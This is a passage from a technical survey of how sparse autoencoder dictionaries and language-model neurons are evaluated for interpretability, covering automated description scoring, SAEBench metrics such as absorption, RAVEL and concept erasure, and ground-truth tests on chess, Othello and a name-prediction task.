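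$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{9}{10}+\tfrac{8}{10}\right) = 0.85$$

Guessing would give 0.5. With only 20 passages, the margin of error on this one latent is about 16 percentage points, so the result is useful mainly as part of an average over many latents.

The latent fires on half the passages in the test set, but most latents fire on very little text. If this latent fires on one passage in 1,000, then in a million passages the scorer would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 on which it fires and wrongly flag 199,800 of the others. Fewer than one in 200 flagged passages would be correct, despite the score of 0.85.

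### What a high score can hide

Testing a description against randomly chosen passages on which the latent does not fire also makes over-broad descriptions look good. Suppose the latent fires only on French recipes, and one passage in 100 is in French. Ten such random passages will contain no French about 90% of the time, and the description "French text" will then get a perfect score. The evaluator has to include French passages that are not recipes to expose the mistake.

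Testing on the natural mix of text instead creates the opposite problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a scorer that always predicts the latent won't fire will be right every time, even if the description leaves out Los Angeles. Evaluators can keep the balanced test and publish separate error rates for passages where the latent fires and passages where it doesn't. Readers could then estimate how well the description would do at the latent's real firing rate.

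Detection is also a poor measure of sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its description. Suppose a "French text" latent doesn't fire on French recipes because another latent has absorbed them. The test's firing examples cannot include French recipes, and its non-firing examples rarely will, so the score stays high. To measure sensitivity, evaluators need to write or select new text that fits the description and check whether the latent fires on it.

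Descriptions are usually based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly, which may show only part of what it responds to. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific units, lists three neurons from a small Gemma model with automated scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The highest-scoring neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A description that covers only one kind of text can score well if most of the activating passages in the test are of that kind.

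A low score is ambiguous too, because the explainer may have described a coherent latent badly. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose avoided this problem by scoring latents without descriptions. One of their methods is an intruder test, in which a judge sees several passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. The judge has to notice the common theme but does not have to put it into words. If the test draws its activating passages only from those that activate the latent most strongly, the judge can still pass by recognising the theme of those passages alone.

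### Clues in the test and unstable scores

Some tests contain clues that have nothing to do with the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. For a dictionary of GPT-2 small, the silent passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the firing passages had 1.9. A rule that counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, while language models that had read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. The rule depended on information about how many marks the silent passages had. A version that used only the visible marks scored 90.2% on 500 further latents, against 84.4% for the language models.

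Simulation has similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia crops its example passages so that the strongest token is usually in the middle, and always predicting that the feature fires on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.73. In OpenAI's neuron data, which mix strongly activating passages with random ones, predicting just the average firing in each passage would give a correlation of 0.29, higher than the 0.16 that GPT-4's token-by-token simulations reached.

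The language models did not necessarily use these clues. When Chen removed the marking clue, one of the original scorers, Llama 3.1 70B, did as well as before. On new passages without the cropping clue, a commercial model's simulations reached a correlation of 0.33 when it was given the correct descriptions and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones, so its simulations depended on the descriptions. Chen did not find that published rankings were wrong, but an absolute score means little if a rule that ignores the description can beat it. High averages also need other controls, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get similar scores.

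Scores also change when evaluators repeat the procedure with different settings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one setting at a time for dictionaries of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured the share of score variation that came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that a latent's score under one setting barely predicts its score under another. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then for Apertus.

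| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable method overall, but drawing a new random set of examples still reordered the latents' scores almost completely. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than expected by chance. Changing the text collection is a less clear test of stability, because a latent may really be more coherent on some kinds of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text.

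This matters most to anyone who uses scores to pick individual latents. A dictionary's average is steadier because random errors partly cancel over hundreds of latents. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Averaging does not remove a shift that affects every latent. The settings together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE design did, for every method and both models. The largest gap between designs on Pythia was between Matryoshka and ReLU dictionaries on simulation, and it nearly disappeared on fuzzing. Two groups' published averages are therefore comparable only if both used the same text, models and scoring method.

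### Latents that fire often and strongly

Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, although some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang measure a latent's dominance, which is its share of the total firing strength on a token, averaged over many tokens:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

In the toy example from the first section, the two active latents had strengths of 2.0 and 0.8, so their shares of the total firing strength were 71% and 29%. In real dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the firing strength on each input, and in some dictionaries more than 30%.

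Zhang and Wang's test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts the latents into four groups by dominance and samples 20 from each. An explainer writes a description of at most 15 words from the 20 passages where a latent fires most strongly. The scorer then gets three other passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's range, and ranks them by firing strength. The score is the share of questions where the scorer gets the order exactly right, so guessing gives about 17%. Dominance determines which latents enter the sample and how Zhang and Wang group the results, but it does not change any latent's score.

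Ranking can catch errors that yes-or-no questions miss. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial latents and gave each a false description that swapped its strong and moderate cases. The ranking method, DAME, rated the correct description higher for all 80 latents, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

Zhang and Wang then tested more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest, and scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap remained with longer descriptions and in a comparison of latents that fired equally often. It was clear in BatchTopK and TopK dictionaries but not significant in Gated or JumpReLU ones. Zhang and Wang suspect that the Gated and JumpReLU results may have differed only because those dictionaries' settings left many latents active.

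An average difference of 2.3 points is small, but the choice of weighting can change the result of a comparison. The middle column below shows the average of Zhang and Wang's results for the four groups.

| Design | All four groups, equal weight | Most dominant quarter only |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 65.9% | 61.5% |
| TopK | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| Gated | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| JumpReLU | 57.9% | 58.7% |

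TopK scores well above Gated when all groups are weighted equally, but slightly below it among the dominant latents. Neither column is a fair ranking of the designs, because the dictionaries differed in sparsity and in the language models they were built for.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one pair from a Pythia-160M dictionary, one latent fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and the two were almost never active together. Adding either direction to the model's activations had much the same effect on its predictions, although someone who read only the latents' descriptions would take them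 for two separate concepts.

Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. But they measure only which latents fire most strongly, and a latent that fires strongly may have little influence on the output. The finding matters most to people who use a dictionary to explain whole activations, because dominant latents will appear in many of their explanations.

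### Ordinary neurons judged by the same evidence

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because neurons had scored badly. The median neuron scored 0 in Anthropic's study, and Cammarata recalls that the OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. But in November 2026 Goodfire, where Cammarata works, argued that neurons in modern models are readable.

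Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only part of its network for each token. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggested that a neuron's strong activations do most of the work. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

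- In detection, a judge used the description to tell passages that fired the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- In simulation, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- In text synthesis, a model used the description to write passages, and these fired the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

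The detection result has the weakness described above, because random text is easy to rule out. The other two tests are more demanding than the usual SAE evaluation. The simulation test checks whether the description captures enough to restore the model's behaviour, and the synthesis test checks whether a neuron responds to new text that fits its description. But all three tests mainly concern strong activations, so a description can pass them without explaining the weaker ones.

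Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions when they analysed what neurons compute. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions a 2013 study of vision models in which individual neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. If random directions can be described equally well, the readability comes from the text or the explainer and is no reason to prefer neurons.

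The share of neurons that count as readable depends heavily on definitions. Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative extremes separately in Qwen3-32B and estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata says it varies with how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations extend to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. The contrast with the old score of 0 also reflects different models and much better tools, so it can't be attributed to the neurons alone.

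The choice of text may matter as much. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong writer testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used, and proposed testing the descriptions on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. People want interpretability partly to anticipate unfamiliar behaviour, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work in the cases that concern them most. The same objection applies to SAE descriptions.

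Other researchers have found partial support for Goodfire's view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promoted the word "John", for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An existing automated description, based on what made the neuron fire, didn't mention the name. Ratings based only on the input can therefore make a neuron or a latent look less coherent than it is.

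Goodfire's 95% can't be compared with a published detection score for an SAE. Its agents could run experiments before writing a description, whereas an SAE explainer usually just reads a set of examples, and the models and test passages also differ. Neurons and dictionary latents may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many latents in transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce what a block of neurons computes, closely match single neurons. The matching neuron's activity almost perfectly predicted when such a latent fired, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance. A good readability rating for one of these latents is not evidence that the dictionary improves on the neurons.

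## Benchmark tasks built on labelled concepts

To rate readability, researchers start with a latent and look for a concept that fits it. They can also start with a concept that people have already labelled, such as the profession of the person in a biography, and look for latents that track it. The labels give each test a right answer, but they describe the text rather than the features the model uses.

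SAEBench is the main collection of such tests. Karvonen and colleagues released a trial version in December 2024 and a substantially revised one in March 2025. Two of its eight metrics need no labelled concepts: loss recovered, which they report alongside L0, and a detection-based automated interpretability score. The other six are k-sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

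The team also trained the dictionaries it compared. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which later reused them, lists 252 SAEs, covering seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity for each of two language models. The designs are ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training to bring it closer to a count of active latents. Each SAE was trained on either layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and all of them used the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in text, layer or training budget can't explain differences between the designs. The target L0 values ran from 20 to 640, but designs that control sparsity only through a penalty can miss their targets, and the results cover L0 values up to about 1,000.

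### k-sparse probing

This test measures how well a few latents can detect a concept. It has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the evaluators take four steps:

1. They run the first 128 tokens of each text through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's firing strength over the tokens.
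2. Using 4,000 training texts, they find the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the label and texts without it.
3. They train a linear probe on those k numbers.
4. They measure the probe's accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

Karvonen and colleagues tested k = 1, 2 and 5 but focused on k = 1, because a concept is easiest to study if one latent represents it. If a dictionary divides "nurse" among several latents, accuracy will be lower at k = 1 and rise as k increases. A probe on the same number of raw activation coordinates scored 0.65, and all the SAEs did much better. But the SAEs' scores were close together, so the test did little to distinguish the designs.

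### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues measured it with a first-letter spelling task, because the first letter of every word is known. They found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

SAEBench uses a revised version of their test. For each letter, the evaluators train a linear probe on the model's activations and treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the feature "starts with this letter". They then use k-sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter. If a second or third latent clearly improves detection, they count it as a main latent too, so that a concept split across several latents does not automatically count as absorbed.

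On each test word that the probe classifies correctly, the evaluators calculate how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction (M) and how much other latents contribute (A). If the main latents supply less than the activation contains, the word's score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

Otherwise it is zero. In the earlier example, the "starts with S" latent did not activate on "snake" and the "snake" latent supplied the letter, so the word would score 1. If the "starts with S" latent supplied 0.6 and the "snake" latent 0.4, the score would be 0.4. The dictionary's score is the average over all the words.

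The original absorption test switched off latents and checked whether the model's spelling got worse. This fails in later layers because the model has already copied the letter information to other tokens. The revised test works at every layer and also detects partial absorption. However, with the published settings, it counts any other latent that contributes along the probe's direction as absorbing, however small the contribution. Some of the measured absorption may therefore be accidental overlap between directions.

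Poor training can also distort the score. In the trial version, ReLU SAEs seemed to show less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the highest absorption of all. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others. Huang and colleagues introduced it in *RAVEL* (2024) to compare several families of interpretability methods. In SAEBench's example, the model knows that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The evaluators try to make it place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French:

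1. They encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. They train a mask, which is a yes-or-no choice for each latent, to select the latents that carry the country but not the other attributes.
3. They copy the selected latents' values from Tokyo to Paris.
4. They decode the result, insert it into the model in place of the activation for "Paris", and let the model complete sentences about the city.

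The cause score is the share of completions in which the target attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. RAVEL averages the two, so a method would score roughly 50% either by copying every latent, which would more or less turn Paris into Tokyo, or by copying none, which would leave Paris unchanged.

SAEBench applies the test to cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes for each. The mask is trained on 7,000 labelled examples, so a good score shows that suitable latents exist, not that a person browsing the dictionary would find them. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions for the attributes, which scored 0.87. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured 0.71 for a Gemma Scope dictionary of the same layer.

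### Unlearning

The unlearning test comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Gemma models. Switching off biology latents did not work, so they had to set the latents to negative values, which pushes the activation away from the concept instead of just removing the concept.

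In SAEBench, the evaluators discard latents that fire too often on Wikipedia and, of the rest, choose the 10 or 20 that fire most often on biology texts. Whenever one of these fires, they replace its strength with a number between −25 and −200. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and on four unrelated subjects, such as geography. The test includes only questions that the unedited model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, so accuracy starts at 100%.

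The evaluators try 16 combinations of settings and reject any that reduce accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%. They then report the lowest accuracy on biology among the rest. Lower is better here, so the result is the best of up to 16 attempts, and it doesn't show how well a user would do with settings chosen in advance.

### A worked case of spurious correlation removal

SCR and TPP set latents to zero. This is a stricter edit than pushing latents to extreme values, which can change a model's behaviour using only a few important latents, even if others also carry the concept. Setting latents to zero removes the concept completely only if the evaluators have found all the latents that carry it.

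SCR automates an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a linear probe on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using a training set in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The probe could therefore rely on profession, gender or both. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

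| Probe | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Biased probe | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| The same probe with 55 gender-related latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| The same probe with 55 gender-related neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Probe trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The biased probe relied mainly on gender. Without the gender-related latents, its accuracy on gender fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on profession rose. The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

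$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}} = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = 0.86$$

The same calculation for neurons gives 0.44.

Marks and colleagues chose these latents using gender labels. In another version of the experiment, a person read examples of what each latent responded to and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession was again 88.5%, which suggests that automatic selection can replace human judgement, at least in this case.

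Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the experiment into a benchmark. They train a second probe to detect the unwanted concept, here gender, and give each latent a score:

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{women}} - \bar a_{\text{men}})$$

Here d is the latent's direction, P is the gender probe's direction, and the bracketed term is the difference between the latent's average firing strengths on the two groups. If d · P is 0.5 and the latent averages 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.2 on biographies of men, its score is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. A latent that fires equally on both groups scores zero, whatever its direction. The evaluators switch off the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative. The main SAEBench results use 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect.

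The amount of bias to remove depends on the first probe. Profession and gender imply the same answer in half of the balanced set and different answers in the other half, where the probe's output can match only one of them. Its accuracies for profession and gender therefore average at most 75%, and in the worked case they average 74.7%. If the probe barely uses gender, switching off gender latents can't improve it much, even if the dictionary is perfect.

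This problem arose with Gemma-2-2B, where the probes relied mostly on profession. The evaluators had to reverse the task, removing profession to improve the detection of gender. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%, while accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%. How much the probe relied on each concept also depended on its training batch size. An SCR score therefore partly reflects decisions about the probe that are unrelated to the dictionary.

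### Targeted probe perturbation

TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in correlation. SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories. The evaluators train a probe for each class, such as "accountant" or "dentist", and identify the latents that contribute most to it. They then switch off the latents for one class at a time and measure every probe's accuracy again. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average fall for the other classes. If switching off the "accountant" latents reduces that probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 2, the result for this class is 0.18.

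In both SCR and TPP, the evaluators add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the edited activation, so the edit is the only change. Any information about gender or profession that the dictionary failed to capture therefore stays in the activation, where the probe can still use it. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later found SCR and TPP too unreliable for judging SAEs.

### The Matryoshka result

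At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, although the project's website describes them as only "near best" on sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs trailed TopK and BatchTopK on the fidelity-sparsity curve, so anyone who chose a design by that curve would have rejected them.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the design with BatchTopK at the same width and an L0 of 40:

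| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption score | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The nested training explains the difference in absorption. The SAE has to reconstruct each activation five times, using only its first 2,048 latents, then its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "snake" latent is only in the largest. The smaller groups must reconstruct the activation for "snake" without the "snake" latent, so they do better if "starts with S" fires. A latent has the same strength in every group, so "starts with S" then fires in the full dictionary too. Nested training makes reconstruction slightly worse and takes about 50% longer.

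Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote both the Matryoshka paper and SAEBench, which is a reason to seek confirmation from other groups. The code and SAEs are public, so others can check the result. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on artificial data, where Matryoshka SAEs did best at probing and at recovering the known features despite poor reconstruction. Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, but according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), its sparsest dictionaries have a target L0 of about 10–20, below the range where SAEBench found the advantage.

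At the other end of the range, above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs also often did no better than other designs, and ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents had the best scores on probing with one latent. Elsewhere, ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered and the lowest scores on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The remaining five designs were often hard to tell apart, although their inventors had mostly promoted them as improvements in reconstruction. P-anneal, for example, did better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered.

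### Wider dictionaries

As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved in every design. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have up to a million latents, fidelity and readability also improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

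Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide dictionaries split general concepts into narrow ones. A small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation, while a large one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each narrow latent is easy to describe, which helps the readability score, but someone who wants to remove punctuation has to find them all.

Switching off 20 latents removes a smaller share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one, which could be a simpler explanation for the SCR result. To check this, the team repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents switched off. Most designs still got worse with width, although ReLU improved from a very low starting point. All the SAEs trained on the same number of tokens, and the team suggests that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

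Width can help with other tasks. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four language models facts about invented authors and then weakened the latents most specific to each author. They divided the resulting increase in loss on the facts to be forgotten by the increase on the facts to be kept. Widening their ReLU SAEs from 4,000 to 64,000 latents raised this ratio from 1.08 to 5.52 for GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 for Llama 3.2 1B, but lowered it from 2.34 to 2.03 for GPT-2 Small. The results don't contradict SAEBench, since the researchers edited 50 to 500 latents and did not need one latent to represent a whole concept, but do show that widening a ReLU SAE doesn't always make it worse.

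### The best sparsity and the choice of model

No single L0 was best for every metric in SAEBench:

| Metric | Where dictionaries tended to do best |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Low L0 |
| Sparse probing, SCR | Often at moderate L0 |
| Loss recovered, absorption | High L0 |
| RAVEL, TPP | High L0, above 400 |

The authors recommend an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise. They did not expect TPP and SCR to differ, because both tests switch off latents and measure the effect on probes. The high values may occur because very sparse dictionaries mix concepts.

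The results also depended on the language model. Fidelity results in Pythia-160M were much like those in Gemma-2-2B, but results for probing, absorption, SCR and TPP differed substantially, and the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. The authors think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly for the tests to work, and they based their main conclusions on Gemma. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against the alternative that the advantage is specific to some models. The main suite can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only one layer from each of two models.

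On Gemma Scope dictionaries, sparse probing scores were higher in later layers, but unlearning scores were near zero in the latest layer tested, regardless of dictionary width.

### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the metrics into one number. Users want different things from a dictionary, and the metrics differ in scale and noise. Any combined score would need arbitrary weights and would hide the trade-offs.

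The figures for Matryoshka and BatchTopK at an L0 of 40 illustrate the problem. One could average the variance explained with one minus the absorption score, so that higher is better for both:

| | Variance explained | 1 − absorption | Simple average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The simple average puts Matryoshka far ahead. The last column averages the metrics after rescaling each one so that the better dictionary gets 1 and the worse one gets 0, a common way to make different scales comparable. The two designs tie on this average. Neither method is wrong, but each rests on a different assumption about how much two points of variance matter.

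Counting wins has a similar weakness, because "best on five of eight metrics" gives every metric equal weight. Three of the five (RAVEL, SCR and TPP) measure how well a dictionary separates concepts, and RAVEL was not among the results in the trial version. A benchmark with more measures of fidelity would have produced a less impressive count for the same dictionaries. Someone choosing a dictionary needs the separate scores and has to decide which metrics resemble the intended job.

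### What the labels leave out

The labelled tests cover only a tiny part of each dictionary. With one latent per task, the 35 probing tasks examine at most 35 of 65,536 latents, or about 0.05%. The other tests add letters of the alphabet, a few attributes of cities and laureates, and one area of biology. The team could not broaden the unlearning test because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets. People also chose all these concepts, which may differ from the concepts the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that such tests can overlook important latents for this reason.

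Small differences in score may also be misleading. Many metrics reached most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. SAEBench cautions that small gains after that point could still reflect major improvements in quality, and that no score captures everything researchers learn from examining latents by hand.

The authors also acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. They kept those tasks to cover more aspects of quality, and they regard sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic tests, not practical uses. Farrell and colleagues found that editing several latents at once for unlearning had side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method.

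### Additions and outside use

Since publication, the team has added a second version of sparse probing, called SAE Probes. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the probe's settings by cross-validation, testing them on held-out parts of the training data. Chanin found SAE Probes the most reliable of the SAEBench metrics he examined, though it still separated variants of one design poorly.

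*CE-Bench* (2025) proposes a different interpretability test and checks it against SAEBench scores for 36 of the SAEBench dictionaries. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that either measures the model's real features, because any error in the SAEBench scores also affects the check.

Anyone can compare the published dictionaries in Neuronpedia's results browser, which plots the metrics for more than 200 SAEs. It keeps the December 2024 and revised results as separate releases, so users can see what changed. Users can also score their own dictionaries with the public code, *SAE Bench*. According to its documentation, the code accepts any SAE that can encode and decode activations, and users can plot their results beside the original suite's stored scores. The team also invites people to contribute new tests. A separate, frozen version of the code reproduces the paper's results.

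A fair comparison requires more than one new dictionary, and the documentation recommends training several, with L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way. In the discussion of Karvonen and colleagues' original announcement, Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B costs about a dollar. Evaluating them takes longer than training them. At the documented rate of 115 minutes per SAE, plus 177 minutes of one-time preparation, running all the tests on six such dictionaries would take about 14 and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

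## Tests in which the right answer is known

A good dictionary can fail a labelled benchmark if the language model doesn't represent the concept that people labelled. To rule this out, researchers need cases where they know what the activations contain. They have found such cases in models trained on board games and in one well-understood language task. They have also generated artificial activations from features they chose.

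### Board-game models

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Linear probes can recover the board position from either model's activations almost perfectly, so the information is there for a dictionary to find.

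The team listed properties of a position that are either true or false, such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 of these properties in chess, and two colours of disc give 128 in Othello. A separate chess list covers strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned. The team then trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them with F1, a standard measure of how well a detector works. If precision P is the share of the detector's positive answers that are right, and recall R is the share of true cases that it finds, then

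$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They used F1 in two ways:

- Coverage measures whether single latents match single properties. For each property, the team found the latent that detects it best and recorded its F1. Coverage is the average over all properties.
- Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the team noted which properties hold at least 95% of the time when a given latent fires. On 1,000 other games, they predicted a property whenever one of its latents fired, and calculated the F1 of the predicted board.

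The table gives the best scores for each method.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Automated readability scores can be similar for trained and random networks, but scores from tests with known answers clearly separate the two. The probes trained on labelled positions also do better than the SAEs, so the dictionaries miss some of what the activations contain.

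Coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because many latents respond to whole configurations of pieces. Suppose a latent fires only on a common opening position that includes a knight on f3. There is a knight on f3 whenever it fires, but if it misses 70% of the positions with a knight there, its F1 is only 0.46. Several such latents together can still be enough to reconstruct the board. Low coverage is therefore hard to interpret, because the state of the board doesn't determine how the model divides it into features. The dictionary may have failed to separate the pieces, or the model itself may represent configurations.

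The new scores sometimes gave different results from the usual ones. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on loss recovered and L0, but the wider ones had better coverage and reconstruction. But both scores were highest near the bend in the fidelity-sparsity curve, where extra active latents begin to add little fidelity. So the curve was a reasonable guide to sparsity here, though it didn't show the benefit of width.

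Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves and that the method works only for these two games. Many latents tracked surface details, such as particular tokens in the list of moves, which neither score measures.

### A supervised dictionary for one language task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda tried something similar with language, using a task that earlier researchers had analysed in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers generate such sentences from templates, so they know which names appear in each one and in what order.

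Makelov and colleagues used this information to build a supervised dictionary, with a direction for each value of each attribute. One simple way to get the direction for "the repeated name is John" is to average the activations over all sentences where that is true and subtract the overall average. They first confirmed that the supervised dictionary approximated the activations well and that editing its directions changed the model's answers as intended. They could then hold SAEs to the same standard.

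The SAEs, trained either on the task's sentences or on general web text, contained interpretable latents for the task, but editing these latents controlled the model less well than editing the supervised directions. The team also noticed two faults. One was "occlusion", in which a concept that affects the model's answer is missing from the latents because another concept has a slightly larger magnitude. The other was "over-splitting", in which a simple yes-or-no feature breaks up into many latents that are harder to interpret.

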